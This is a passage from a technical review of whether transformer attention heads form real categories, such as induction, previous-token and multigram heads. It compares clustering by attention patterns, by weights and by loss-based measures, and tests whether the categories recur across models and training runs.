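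The evidence for the induction cluster is stronger. In ESM-3, its average induction score is more than ten times that of either other cluster. Since the score cannot be negative, the other two clusters' averages are low enough that at most 14 of their 142 heads could score 0.3 or more. The induction heads also account for a larger share of what their layer writes than the other heads do. In ESM-C, the induction cluster has an average score of 0.493, compared with 0.041 or less for the others.

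Finding this category in protein models is striking, but the study's design made it more likely. Every sequence contained a repeat, and the researchers had selected heads for their effect on completing repeats. That selection may also explain why no sink cluster appeared, even though attention to the start and end markers was one of the features. Sink heads would rarely affect repeat completion enough to be included.

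Some heads also fit more than one description. In ESM-3, 13 of the 43 amino-acid heads focused their attention unusually sharply inside repeated segments, compared with 3 of 28 in ESM-C. The cluster label does not show this difference.

### Learning the features

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* treats each attention pattern as an image. The researchers hid half of the image's square patches and trained a network to reconstruct them, which it could do well only by learning what attention patterns usually look like. They then used the network's internal summary of each pattern, a list of 512 numbers, as its features, so they didn't have to choose features such as diagonals or stripes by hand.

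The patterns came from StarCoder2, a family of models that write computer code. The researchers took Java files and masked particular items, such as variable names, closing brackets and line endings, for the models to fill in. There were 11 tasks in total, including one that masked random stretches of code and one that used random tokens as input. Each task supplied 10,000 inputs, so every head produced about 110,000 patterns.

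This gave between 79 and 211 million patterns per model, too many to cluster together, so the researchers handled each head separately. They used UMAP to reduce the 512 numbers to eight, then ran HDBSCAN, a relative of DBSCAN that does not need one fixed radius. Each cluster is a group of patterns within one head, so the clusters show how varied that head's attention is but not which heads belong together.

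In the 3-billion-parameter model, most heads produced only a few clusters. Heads in the 7-billion-parameter model were much more varied, especially in the later layers. The 15-billion-parameter model had fewer highly varied heads than the 7-billion one, so variety did not grow steadily with size.

The number of clusters does not measure how many jobs a head has. A head that follows a single rule may produce very different patterns on Java and on random tokens, and these could form separate clusters. UMAP can also break up a continuum before clustering.

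Judging by eye, the researchers compare one attention pattern, with bands parallel to the diagonal, to an induction head, and patterns with vertical lines to heads that attend to rare words or single letters. A local head could also produce bands near the diagonal, and telling the two apart would require an induction score.

The square-shaped patterns did not fit the existing taxonomy well, and they also show a limit of the learned features, because two patterns with similar squares landed in different clusters. The researchers attribute this to the network, which summarises the whole image instead of breaking it into parts, so the same motif at a different size can get a different summary. Each head was also clustered separately, so squares from two different heads could never share a cluster. Using learned features means choosing a network instead of choosing what to measure, and the choice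 of network also determines which patterns count as similar.

The researchers tested whether the clusters could predict if the model's completion was correct, which was information they had not used to form the clusters. They based each prediction on which cluster each head's pattern fell into. Accuracy ranged from 55% to 70% depending on the task, compared with 50% for guessing, so the clusters carry some information about the model's performance. The original 512 numbers might predict it just as well, in which case grouping the patterns into clusters would add nothing.

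### Fresh clusters against fixed templates

Another approach is to cluster each model's heads from scratch and compare the clusters with profiles fixed beforehand. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* did this for 17 models, including Llama-3.1-70B, the source of the profiles.

The models had to complete eight patterns such as AAABAAA, where the answer is B, with words in place of the letters. The researchers measured how each head divided its attention among the seven visible items just before the answer, averaged over 25 sequences per pattern, which gave 8 × 7 = 56 numbers per head. They subtracted the average for each position so that a general preference for the last item, for example, would not count.

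In Llama-3.1-70B, the twenty heads that best matched human brain recordings formed three clusters. Nine "novelty" heads attended more to items that occur only once, seven "repetition" heads attended more to repeated items, and the other four resembled both groups. The researchers averaged the profiles in each of the two named clusters and used the averages as templates.

They then applied hierarchical clustering to the top twenty heads of each model, cutting the tree at a fixed height. This produced between 3 and 13 clusters per model. If twenty heads form 13 clusters, at least six contain a single head. The researchers compared the three largest clusters in each model with the templates, counting a correlation of 0.5 or more as a match. They found a novelty-like cluster in all 17 models and a repetition-like one in 13.

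The perfect result for novelty is less informative than the recurrence of the repetition cluster in 13 models, because more heads match the novelty template. On average, 46.7% of all the heads in a model match it, while only 17.5% match the repetition template. A random sample of twenty heads would therefore contain about nine that match the novelty template, so a sizeable novelty-like cluster would be likely in almost any such sample.

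Fresh clusters and templates also picked out similar heads. For each profile, the researchers compared the heads that matched the template with those in the most similar cluster. Of all the heads in the two sets combined, about 74% were in both, roughly the overlap when two groups of seven share six members. The two sets were identical in only 4 of the 17 models for each profile. Some agreement was to be expected, since both methods used the same 56 numbers and a cutoff based on a correlation of 0.5.

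The profiles do differ in how much removing their heads reduces accuracy, which the researchers measured separately. Removing heads in order of their similarity to the repetition template reduced accuracy by up to 11.2 percentage points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads usually reduced accuracy less than removing random ones. These results support the contrast between the profiles but don't show a gap between them, because the same results would be expected if the profiles were opposite ends of a scale.

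Heads with similar attention profiles also don't necessarily have similar functions. Like the novelty heads, heads chosen for their large effect on the answer tended to attend to the item that occurs once, which is the correct answer in five of the eight patterns. A cluster based on attention can therefore combine heads that supply the answer with heads that attend to it but contribute little.

The inputs also determined which groups could appear. Novelty and repetition stand out partly because the sequences consist of repeated and unrepeated items. The 56 numbers exclude attention to the opening marker and to everything else outside the sequence, so this analysis could not have found sinks or previous-token heads as groups.

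### Grouping heads by their weights

A researcher can avoid choosing texts by comparing the heads' weights. Yamagiwa and colleagues did this with a measure called the projection kernel. The residual stream in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but each of a head's four weight matrices uses only 64 of the possible directions. These directions span a subspace, and the projection kernel measures how far two subspaces overlap. It finds the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, then the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on. If θᵢ is the angle between the directions in pair i, then:

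PK = Σᵢ cos²θᵢ

The result is 64 for identical subspaces, 0 for subspaces at right angles, and about 64² / 768 = 5.3 for two random subspaces.

Yamagiwa and colleagues used their revised labels for GPT-2 small to test whether heads with the same hand-made label had similar weights. They compared matrices of the same type, such as two heads' query matrices. On average, a pair of heads with the same label scored as more similar than another pair about 81% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

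This is still far from recovering the categories. Pairs with the same label are very rare. Only 15 of the 10,296 pairs consist of two induction heads. When the researchers ranked the pairs by overlap and looked for those with a given label, the average precision was only 4.7%. The weights contain some information about the hand-made categories, but most of the highest-scoring pairs combine heads from different categories or include unlabelled heads. Part of the problem may be the labels, which come largely from one task. Yamagiwa and colleagues acknowledge that a similarity measure could capture real relationships that these labels miss.

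Their method also led them to a role missing from the original list. They used the weights to draw a diagram linking heads whose outputs overlap with what later heads read, and L4H7 had unusually many links. They guessed that it reads information at the current token and passes it on. A separate measurement of attention supported this guess. L4H7 attends mostly to the current token, which makes it an "identity head", a type already known from other research.

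*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* uses weights to place heads in a continuous space instead of assigning each one to a category. It describes each head by the directions that singular value decomposition finds in its QK and OV circuits. This method breaks a matrix into pairs of input and output directions and gives each pair a strength, called a singular value. Heads could still form separate clusters in the continuous space, so the representation alone does not rule out discrete types.

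A spectral taxonomy keeps only the singular values of each head's QK circuit and discards the directions. K-means clustering on these values can separate heads that rely on a few strong directions from heads that use many weaker ones. These groups need not match named categories such as induction heads or local heads. Rotating a QK circuit can make it respond to entirely different content without changing its singular values, so two heads with identical spectra can attend to unrelated things. A researcher would have to run the model on text to find out whether the heads in a group behave similarly.

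## What groups appear when heads are sorted by their role in learning?

Grouping heads by where they attend doesn't show what they contribute to the model's predictions. Two newer measurements are based on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. The refined local learning coefficient estimates how precisely training has to set a head's weights to keep the loss low. Susceptibility compares how small changes to a head affect one prediction with how they affect predictions in general. Neither measurement uses attention patterns, so if the groups they produce matched types such as "induction head", that would be a different kind of evidence for those types.

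### How precisely training has to set a head

Suppose a researcher slightly changes the weights of one head and leaves the rest of the model alone. Many of these changes will raise the loss, but some will make almost no difference. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings that raise the loss by less than t. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, define the coefficient by how quickly this volume shrinks as the limit gets stricter:

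λ = −log₂ [V(t/2) / V(t)], as t approaches 0

If moving a single weight by w raises the loss by w², then V(t) is proportional to √t. Halving t divides the volume by √2, so λ is 1/2. If the loss rises by w⁴, which is flatter near zero, λ is 1/4. If the weight has no effect, λ is 0. For a whole head, λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify weights that halve the remaining excess loss, so Wang and colleagues treat it as a measure of the head's complexity.

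Nobody can compute this volume directly for a transformer. The researchers instead sample weight settings near the trained ones, using random noise, a pull towards low loss and a penalty for moving too far away. Their estimate is:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss of the trained model)

The factor nβ controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss. "Refined" means the researcher can vary only one head's weights, measure the loss on only one kind of text, or both. Wang and colleagues cannot check the estimates against true values in a transformer, but they believe the estimates rank heads correctly. The method also assumes the loss is at a local minimum, which is unlikely in the middle of training.

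### Clustering heads by their training curves

Wang and colleagues studied a transformer with two layers of eight heads, no multilayer perceptrons and about 3 million parameters. They classified its 16 heads by hand as two previous-token heads, one current-token head, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens, not necessarily adjacent, such as "neither" followed later by "nor".

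They estimated each head's coefficient throughout training and ran k-means on the resulting curves in each layer. With two clusters, k-means split layer 1 into the two induction heads and the six multigram heads, and three other clustering methods gave the same split. Picking two of the eight heads at random would have a 1 in 28 chance of producing this pair, so the result is good evidence that the induction heads in this model develop differently from the other heads in their layer.

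The match in layer 0 is less clear. The main text reports that the clusters coincide with the hand-made types, but the appendix describes an exception. With two clusters, the multigram head L0H0 joined the previous-token and current-token heads. With three clusters, either L0H0 or the current-token head split off from that group, depending on the algorithm. L0H0 was not grouped with the other multigram heads in either case.

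The history of L0H0 may explain this. After 8,500 of the 50,000 training steps, it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it only later became an ordinary multigram head. The hand-made label describes the finished model, while the curve also reflects what the head did earlier. Two heads with similar final roles can therefore fall in different clusters.

Wang and colleagues chose the number of clusters by eye. They also tried the silhouette score and two similar measures, but they found that these worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. Raising the number of clusters to four in layer 1 split the multigram heads into three pairs. One pair, L1H3 and L1H5, specialises in matching an opening element with a closing one, but they saw no obvious difference in function between the other two pairs.

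The two induction heads also differ from each other. Their coefficients on ordinary text were nearly the same at the end of training, but L1H6's coefficient on computer code was much higher. When the researchers disabled L1H6, the worst-affected predictions more often involved punctuation and special characters than when they disabled L1H7.

A simpler measure, based on the curvature of the loss, separated the layer-1 heads less well. Wang and colleagues thought that, by this measure, L1H6 could plausibly belong with most of the multigram heads. Whether both induction heads separate from the rest therefore depends partly on how the researchers measured the loss around the trained weights.

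### A category for the remaining heads

The label "multigram" was given to every head that was not a previous-token, current-token or induction head. It covers 11 of the 16 heads, so much of the agreement between clusters and types comes from these heads being grouped together.

The label does have some content. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average and collected the 1,000 predictions that suffered most, out of a sample of 100,000. They then checked each prediction against four kinds of pattern, in this order:

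1. A sequence repeated from earlier in the text.
2. A pair of matching elements, such as brackets, quotation marks or "neither … nor".
3. A known phrase with a gap, such as "prevent … from".
4. An unbroken sequence of tokens that occurs at least twice among the collected predictions.

These patterns explained almost all the affected predictions for every head, in some cases only after the researchers inspected the examples by hand. But the fourth test is easy to pass, because any recurring sequence counts. The category also contains very different heads. Matching elements accounted for 98% of the predictions collected for L1H5, while L1H0 specialises in numbers, prices and phrases such as "years ago".

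The multigram heads in layer 1 may also form a continuum. Heads with higher coefficients at the end of training tended to have memorised more multigrams, as one would expect if the heads differ in degree.

Wang and colleagues followed the coefficients through training and found a circuit that gives stronger support for grouping the multigram heads. They measured the coefficients on predictions made by a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple multigrams. From around step 8,500 of 50,000, the layer-0 multigram heads seemed to lose information about these simple patterns. L0H7, for example, helped complete words such as "transformation" early in training but later became involved in closing brackets.

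The researchers suspected that these heads had begun to support the multigram heads in layer 1. To test this, they disabled the layer-0 multigram heads only where their output fed into L1H5, the bracket-matching head. By the end of training, this made the model worse at closing nested brackets but had little effect on simple ones. Comparing the weights also showed that the layer-1 multigram heads were reading more from the layer-0 ones, with the connections strengthening at about the same time.

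This gives at least some of the remaining heads a shared mechanism, which Boyd's account of natural kinds requires. But the intervention covered only one receiving head and one task. The mechanism also links heads with different roles, since heads in layer 0 supply information that heads in layer 1 use. The evidence therefore supports "multigram circuit" better than "multigram head" as the name of a single type.

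### Susceptibility and its sign

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a component would respond if one token became slightly more common after a particular context in the training data. They do not have to retrain the model, because they prove that this response equals a covariance they can estimate from small changes to the existing weights. For a component C, a context x and a next token y:

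χ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓ(w) − L(w)]

Here w* denotes the trained weights, and w denotes nearby weights that differ from w* only in C. L is the average loss over all text, and ℓ is the loss on predicting y after x. The covariance is positive if the changes that raise L most raise ℓ even more.

For example, three changes to a head might have these effects:

| Change | Rise in average loss | Rise in loss on token 1 | Rise in loss on token 2 |
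|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Susceptibility | – | −0.013 | +0.013 |

Damaging the head hurts the prediction of token 1 more than average, so the susceptibility is negative. Baker and colleagues call this expression, which they interpret as the head helping to predict the token. For token 2, the loss is lower after the more damaging changes, so the susceptibility is positive. They call this suppression, because the intact head seems to make the token less likely. Before comparing tokens, they subtract each head's average susceptibility, so the signs in their results are relative to that average.

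This interpretation follows from the formula, but other measurements do not clearly confirm it. In the heads that Baker and colleagues checked, a token's susceptibility had almost no correlation with the change in its loss when they removed the head, and no clear relation to the head's direct effect on the token's logit. The researchers take the head-removal result as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. That result also means that a negative susceptibility cannot replace an ablation as evidence that a head supports a prediction.

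### Separating induction heads from the rest

Baker and colleagues used the same 16-head model as Wang and colleagues. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several sources, including code, legal opinions and scientific papers. For each layer, they built a table with one row per token in context and one column per head, then applied PCA to it.

| Component | Variance in layer 0 | Variance in layer 1 | Main contrast |
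|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% | Tokens that all the heads express or suppress together |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% | Heads in the induction circuit and the other heads |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% | Partly heads that match brackets |

The first component mostly distinguishes the starts of words from their ends. All the heads had similar weights, or loadings, on it, so it does little to tell them apart. The induction, previous-token and current-token heads had positive loadings on the second component, and all the others had negative loadings. These circuit heads tended to express repeated sequences while the others suppressed them, and the pattern was reversed for the ends of words.

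The second component matters despite its small share of the total variance, because it accounts for about 39% of the variance that remains in layer 0 and 45% in layer 1 once the shared response is removed. Its small share of the total does show that the heads in this model respond to most tokens in much the same way, and that the hand-made types describe small departures from this common response.

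PCA would have split the heads into a positive and a negative group in any case. Its components are at right angles, so if the first has nearly equal loadings on every head, the loadings on the second must add up to roughly zero. The evidence is which heads fell on each side. The eight heads of one layer can be divided into two groups in 127 ways, and the induction circuit ended up on one side in all four training runs that Baker and colleagues examined, so chance is a poor explanation for the grouping.

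But the match depends on how one defines the circuit. The standard account includes only previous-token and induction heads, whereas Baker and colleagues also count the current-token head, L0H5. Wang and colleagues had written that they did not fully understand what that head does. If L0H5 is not part of the circuit, the second component in layer 0 combines two types of head.

PCA also places heads on a continuous scale rather than sorting them into clusters. Dividing heads by the sign of their loadings can produce two groups even if there is no gap between them. The result is therefore evidence that induction heads and multigram heads differ in this model, but it does not show that they form separate clusters.

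The two studies are also not fully independent. They examined the same small model, and both included researchers from the research organisation Timaeus. Their measurements are closely related too, since a susceptibility is approximately the rate at which a head's refined coefficient changes when the data change. The independent agreement is between these loss-based measurements and the older attention-based labels, and it is strongest for the induction heads.

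### Grouping tokens instead of heads

Both the rows and the columns of a susceptibility table can be grouped. Each row describes how all the heads respond to one token in context, so a cluster of rows is a group of predictions that depend on the heads in a similar way, rather than a group of heads.

Tokens can form sharp clusters even if the heads vary continuously. Similarly, in a table of exam marks with one row per question and one column per student, the questions may fall into clear groups, such as algebra and geometry, even if the students range smoothly from strong in algebra to strong in geometry.

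Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, used UMAP to map tokens from the same 16-head model at several points in training. They coloured the tokens by eight hand-made patterns: word starts, word parts, word ends, repeated sequences, spacing, brackets, formatting and numbers. The finished map was long and thin because most of the variation still lay along the first principal component. The colours formed bands along it, with repeated sequences on one side and word ends on the other.

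These bands developed during training. The map showed no division between repeated sequences and word ends after 9,000 steps but a clear one by 17,500 steps, roughly the period over which the induction circuit forms. The change also appeared outside the map, as the share of variance along the second component rose from 2.3% to 6.4% among the repeated sequences.

The researchers also found an unexpected group. By step 9,000, some of the spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, had moved away from the main body of the map. These tokens all came just after other spacing tokens. By the end of training, the group had rejoined the main body as a projection, which the researchers named the "spacing fin". Tokens farther out on the fin usually had more spacing tokens before them, up to 665.

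"Spacing" was already one of the eight patterns, so the discovery was a division within a hand-made category. The colours made this division easier to see but did not affect the map's layout. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to distinguish and count spacing tokens, possibly using many heads together, but they have not found the mechanism.

The fin looks more like a continuum than a type. Its tokens vary steadily with the number of preceding spaces, and it is attached to the rest of the map. UMAP can create or close gaps, but the researchers also averaged the original susceptibilities by number of preceding spaces and found the same gradual change. The fin may be less prominent in other models, because this one had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, so a space was often its own token.

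### Finding 510 clusters in Pythia-14M

In January 2026, Gordon, Baker and colleagues published a larger study, *Towards Spectroscopy*, which used a clustering algorithm instead of visual inspection. They analysed Pythia-14M, an open language model with 14 million parameters. They sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 sources, 780,000 in total, and measured the susceptibility of 32 model components to each token. They then subtracted the average response across components, which would otherwise have dominated the distances between tokens.

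Next, they built a network that linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours, with stronger links between closer tokens. They looked for groups with low conductance, which means that few of a group's links lead outside it:

conductance of a group = weight of links leaving the group / total weight of links at its members

If the group contains more than half of the network's total weight, the denominator uses the rest of the network instead. The result is close to 0 for a well-separated group and can be at most 1. The search worked as follows:

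1. Pick a random token that the search has not yet covered.
2. Rank the tokens around it by how often a random walk would visit them if it kept returning to the start.
3. Go down the ranking and find the cutoff that gives the group with the lowest conductance.
4. Discard the group if it contains fewer than 20 tokens or more than 99% of those the walk reached. Otherwise, save it as a cluster.
5. Set aside the tokens covered and repeat until fewer than 0.1% are left.

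The search found 510 clusters with an average of 976 tokens each, or about 498,000 altogether, so more than a third of the sample belonged to no cluster. Being able to leave tokens out is an advantage over k-means, which assigns every token to a cluster. But the listed steps include no upper limit on conductance, and Gordon and colleagues did not compare the result with artificial data known to have no groups.

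Many clusters separated different uses of the same token. Asterisks that meant multiplication were in a different cluster from those that marked italics, and dollar signs that opened a formula were separated from those that closed one. Other clusters grouped different tokens with a similar use, such as "will", "must" and "should" after a subject. A language model wrote the labels and people reviewed them. The researchers judged that in most of a random sample of 30 clusters, one theme described more than 90% of the examples.

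The text sources also affected which clusters appeared. One of the 13 sources was a set of mathematics problems, computer-generated from fixed templates. It supplied as many tokens as English Wikipedia, and many clusters concern details of its format, such as the double space between multiple-choice answers. A different mix of text would probably have produced different clusters.

To test whether the shape of the loss mattered, Gordon and colleagues repeated the analysis with random changes to the weights, without favouring changes that kept the loss low. They found 288 clusters, which were smaller than the original ones and contained less varied tokens. Opening and closing quotation marks no longer formed separate clusters. The original measurement therefore captured distinctions that the random changes did not. But the random changes still produced hundreds of clusters, so the number of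 clusters alone is weak evidence of real divisions.

### Comparing the clusters with SAE features

Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose reliability is disputed. No suitable SAEs were available for Pythia-14M, so they used three trained on different layers of Pythia-70M, each with 32,768 features. A feature matched a cluster if, in at least 80% of the examples they checked, its activation on the relevant token was in the top tenth of its activations on the surrounding text and above a small minimum.

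By this standard, 259 of the 510 clusters (50.8%) had a match. Most of the matching features met the activity threshold on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters. The two methods found some of the same patterns even in different models. This is encouraging because an SAE learns from a model's activations, while susceptibilities come from changes to its weights.

However, in many clusters the predicted token is always the same, so a feature that responds to that token in any context would match. The low match rate on randomly chosen clusters does not rule this out, because those clusters mostly contain other tokens. A harder comparison would use examples of the same token from outside the cluster, such as asterisks used for italics when testing a multiplication cluster.

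The other 251 clusters are not necessarily mistakes, because the two methods may divide the same patterns differently. Several SAE features can be active on the same token, while the clustering puts each token in at most one group. Gordon and colleagues warn against reading the result as a one-to-one correspondence.

### Larger models

Gordon and colleagues then measured the same tokens in five larger Pythia models, with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the original 510 clusters and calculated their conductance in each new network of neighbours. The conductance was well below 1 in every model, compared with about 1 for random sets of tokens. Tokens that were close together in the smallest model therefore tended to stay close in the larger ones.

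Random sets are a weak comparison here too, because tokens that share an identity or come from the same kind of text would probably stay closer together than random ones in any competent model. The test shows that the clusters reflect patterns that larger models also respond to, but it doesn't show that the boundaries between clusters stay in the same place.

Clustering each larger model from scratch gave 241 to 358 clusters, fewer than in Pythia-14M, although a more capable model might be expected to distinguish more patterns. Most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. The researchers suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, that distances become noisier with more components, and that responses to many patterns may blur the clusters together. The results don't show whether these effects explain the lower counts or whether larger models have fewer sharp divisions.

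The evidence about heads comes from a much smaller model, so neither the 510 clusters nor their persistence in larger models shows that "induction head" or "multigram head" is a real type in a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Even that model is small by current standards. Baker and colleagues do not expect PCA alone to be enough for larger models, and they leave open whether more complex methods would find the more complex structure in those models.

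Baker and colleagues measured all 384 heads in Pythia-410M for about $2,000 and all 384 in Pythia-1.4B for about $5,000, each at a single point in training, so cost is not the main obstacle at this scale. With 384 heads instead of eight per layer, researchers could look for gaps between groups and compare the result with artificial data that have no gaps.

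## Do head categories hold across training runs, models and training time?

A category of heads is more credible if it reappears when the model is retrained, since a group that arose by accident in one run should not appear again in the next. Baker and colleagues found the induction circuit in all four runs they examined, but all four used the same 16-head design. Other researchers have compared dozens of training runs, different kinds of attention and different stages of training.

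### What recurrence can show

Finding a category in every training run does not show that it is discrete. Heads in every run could vary along the same continuum, just as every generation has tall people even though height is continuous. A category can also recur because researchers applied the same test each time. If they label the top 2% of heads by induction score, they will find "induction heads" in any model, even an untrained one. A fixed cutoff is more informative because a model may have no heads above it.

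Anyone comparing heads across models must decide what counts as the same head. Head numbers don't help, because swapping two heads in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott suggests five kinds of correspondence. Heads in two models may perform the same function, sit at a similar depth, form at a similar point in training, connect to similar components, or occupy a similar region of the space of weights or activations. Trott thinks that only the first is strictly necessary, but that each further match strengthens the case that the heads correspond.

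### Previous-token heads in 36 runs

Trott tested this on previous-token heads in four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine random starts for each size. At 16 points in training, he computed every head's previous-token score on English stories and recorded the highest score in each model.

That score rose sharply around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training text. A single curve fitted to all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation. In larger models, the score tended to start rising slightly earlier and reach a higher peak.

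Some head always has the highest score, but the test does not guarantee that this score will become high or rise at the same time in every run. The shared timing is therefore good evidence that training reliably produces heads with this attention pattern. The experiment did not examine how these heads affect the output.

The location of these heads was less consistent. In the smallest model, the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. The location results also changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by attention to the current one, while the timing results held up.

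### Matching heads without labels

In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads in a model without first sorting them into categories. They trained models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four covered every combination of layer count (2, 4 or 8), heads per layer (8 or 16), multilayer perceptrons (with or without) and training algorithm (one of two). The other two were versions of GPT-2 small, one for each algorithm. They trained each smaller configuration 50 times and each GPT-2 version 5 times.

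They scored each head's stability as follows:

1. Run two refits on the same 100 prompts and save their attention patterns.
2. Take a head in the first refit and compute the cosine similarity between its pattern and that of every head in the same layer of the second. Average over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest of these averages, which identifies the best match.
4. Repeat with every other refit and average the results.

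For head i in one of N refits, this gives:

Sᵢ = 1/(N − 1) × Σₙ maxⱼ meanₚ cos(Aᵢ(p), Aₙⱼ(p))

Here Aᵢ(p) is the head's attention pattern on prompt p, and Aₙⱼ(p) is the pattern of head j in refit n. A score of 1 means every refit contains a head with an identical pattern.

In a model with eight layers of eight heads, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again. The other 8-layer models and GPT-2 small also had their least stable layer somewhere in the middle, and the difference between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models.

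The researchers then let each head match a head in any layer. Scores rose only slightly, and most of the best matches still came from the same layer, though heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers. Heads that lacked a counterpart in the same layer therefore generally lacked one elsewhere in the model too.

### What counts as a high score?

The score clearly dips in the middle layers, but 0.70 is hard to interpret because Bali and colleagues do not report a score for unrelated heads. Two features of the method also raise the score.

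The score keeps only each head's best match, so even unrelated heads can score high. If their similarities were independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of eight would average 0.89 and the best of 16 would average 0.94. Several heads can also share the same match. A model with five previous-token heads could score perfectly against a refit that has only one, so the score is weak evidence of whether the number of heads of each kind recurs.

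Second, sinks make attention patterns similar. Suppose two heads each give 0.8 of their attention to the first token and 0.2 to another token, which differs between the heads. The cosine similarity between these rows is 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94, although the heads share only the sink. Induction heads often look like sink heads on ordinary text, so comparisons on prompts without repetition may match an induction head with a head that never does induction.

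Stability also depended on prompt length, falling sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens. In a very short prompt, attention patterns can't differ much because the first token can attend only to itself and the second only to itself and the first.

A useful baseline would be each head's similarity to its best match among the other heads in the same layer of the same model. If its counterpart in a refit is no more similar than that, the refits share the layer's general behavior but not that particular head. Bali and colleagues measured something related, the average similarity between heads in the same layer. Heads within early and late layers resembled one another, while those within middle layers were more distinct. Some of the high stability in the early and late layers may therefore come from heads that are nearly interchangeable.

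When the researchers removed heads one at a time, the less stable ones tended to be relatively more important in later layers, though the correlations were small and noisy. The residual stream scored as more stable than the heads that write to it. The two scores use different similarity measures, so they are not directly comparable, but the result would make sense if models from different training runs perform similar computations overall and divide them differently among their heads.

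### The effect of weight decay

Half of the configurations used the standard training algorithm Adam. The others used AdamW, which adds weight decay, meaning it shrinks the weights slightly at each step. AdamW made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models with multilayer perceptrons and in all the models without them, while performance hardly changed.

Bali and colleagues suspected that large weights contributed to the instability, because layers with larger query weights (the part of the QK circuit applied to the attending token) tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was negative in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, though it ranged from −0.96 to −0.03.

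Weight decay may also raise the score partly by flattening attention patterns. Larger query weights can make a head concentrate its attention on fewer tokens, and two concentrated patterns overlap less by chance than two diffuse ones. The baseline described above would help test this explanation, since flatter patterns would also raise the similarity between neighbouring heads. Under either explanation, how well heads recur depends on the training recipe as well as on the architecture and data.

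### Induction heads under other kinds of attention

In a standard transformer, each head computes a key and a value for every token. The key helps determine how much attention the token receives, and the value contains what the head can copy from it. Multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek, compresses the residual stream into a short vector in each layer. All the heads in the layer use that vector to compute their values and the part of their keys that does not encode position.

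S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters and 24 layers of eight heads. All five induction heads they detected were in layer 12. The strongest previous-token heads were in layers 2, 3 and 10, early enough for the induction heads to use their output. The researchers suggest that sharing a compressed vector encourages induction heads to form in the same layer.

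The study suggests that induction heads can form under compressed attention, but it gives only weak evidence that compression determines where they form. S and colleagues trained one model once and had no standard model trained on the same data for comparison. Induction heads can also share a layer without compression, as L5H1 and L5H5 do in GPT-2 small. The five heads scored only 0.19 to 0.25, but these scores can't be compared with the cutoff of 0.3 used in some other research, because S and colleagues measured them on simple children's stories instead of repeated random tokens.

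Another memory-saving design, grouped-query attention, makes several heads share the same keys and values. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Qwen2.5 models that use it with three standard Pythia models. It counted how many heads had to be removed to cause 80% of the possible damage on a task with repeated random tokens. The two larger Pythia models needed 22 and 28 removals, while the Qwen models needed between two and six.

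Part of this difference may come from the unit of counting. In Qwen2.5-7B, seven heads share each set of keys and values, so removing six shared sets would affect 42 heads. The two families also differ in their training data and methods, as Venkatesh acknowledges.

On the name task, removing a single head was enough in every Qwen model. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head was in the first layer, whereas the name movers of GPT-2 small are in layers 9 and 10. Removing a first-layer head from either of these Qwen models also destroyed almost all of its ability to recall facts. Such a head probably does some early processing that many tasks need, so it would be a mistake to call it Qwen's name mover.

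### Retrievers, mixers and resets

Mudarisov's group proposed a taxonomy meant to apply to any model. Mudarisov, Petrova and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, sort heads by which token contributes most to their output. In the revised version of the paper, the rule works as follows:

1. At each position, multiply the attention each token receives by the length of its value vector, and find the token with the largest product.
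2. Record whether that token is the current token, the first token or some other token.
3. Take the most common answer across positions in each text, then across texts.

A head's category depends on which token usually has the largest product of attention weight and value vector length. The head is a "retriever" if it is the current token, a "mixer" if it is the first token and a "reset" head if it is another token. Including the length matters because attention sinks usually have short value vectors. If the first token receives 0.8 of the attention but its value vector is a tenth of the usual length, its product is 0.08, which is less than the 0.1 for an ordinary token with 0.1 of the attention.

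The researchers applied the rule to five models. These are the results on web text:

| Model | Heads | Retriever | Mixer | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1,024 | 6.5% | 19.9% | 73.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 11.1% | 60.0% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,024 | 6.0% | 41.1% | 52.9% |
| Gemma-2B | 144 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-7B | 448 | 17.2% | 50.7% | 32.1% |

All three types appear in every model, but this is a weak form of recurrence because the rule gives every head one of the three labels. The proportions vary widely, even within the Llama family. For most of the models, they changed little on Wikipedia text, although the number of mixers in Llama-2-7B rose from 204 to 245. Even where the totals stayed similar, individual heads may have changed labels.

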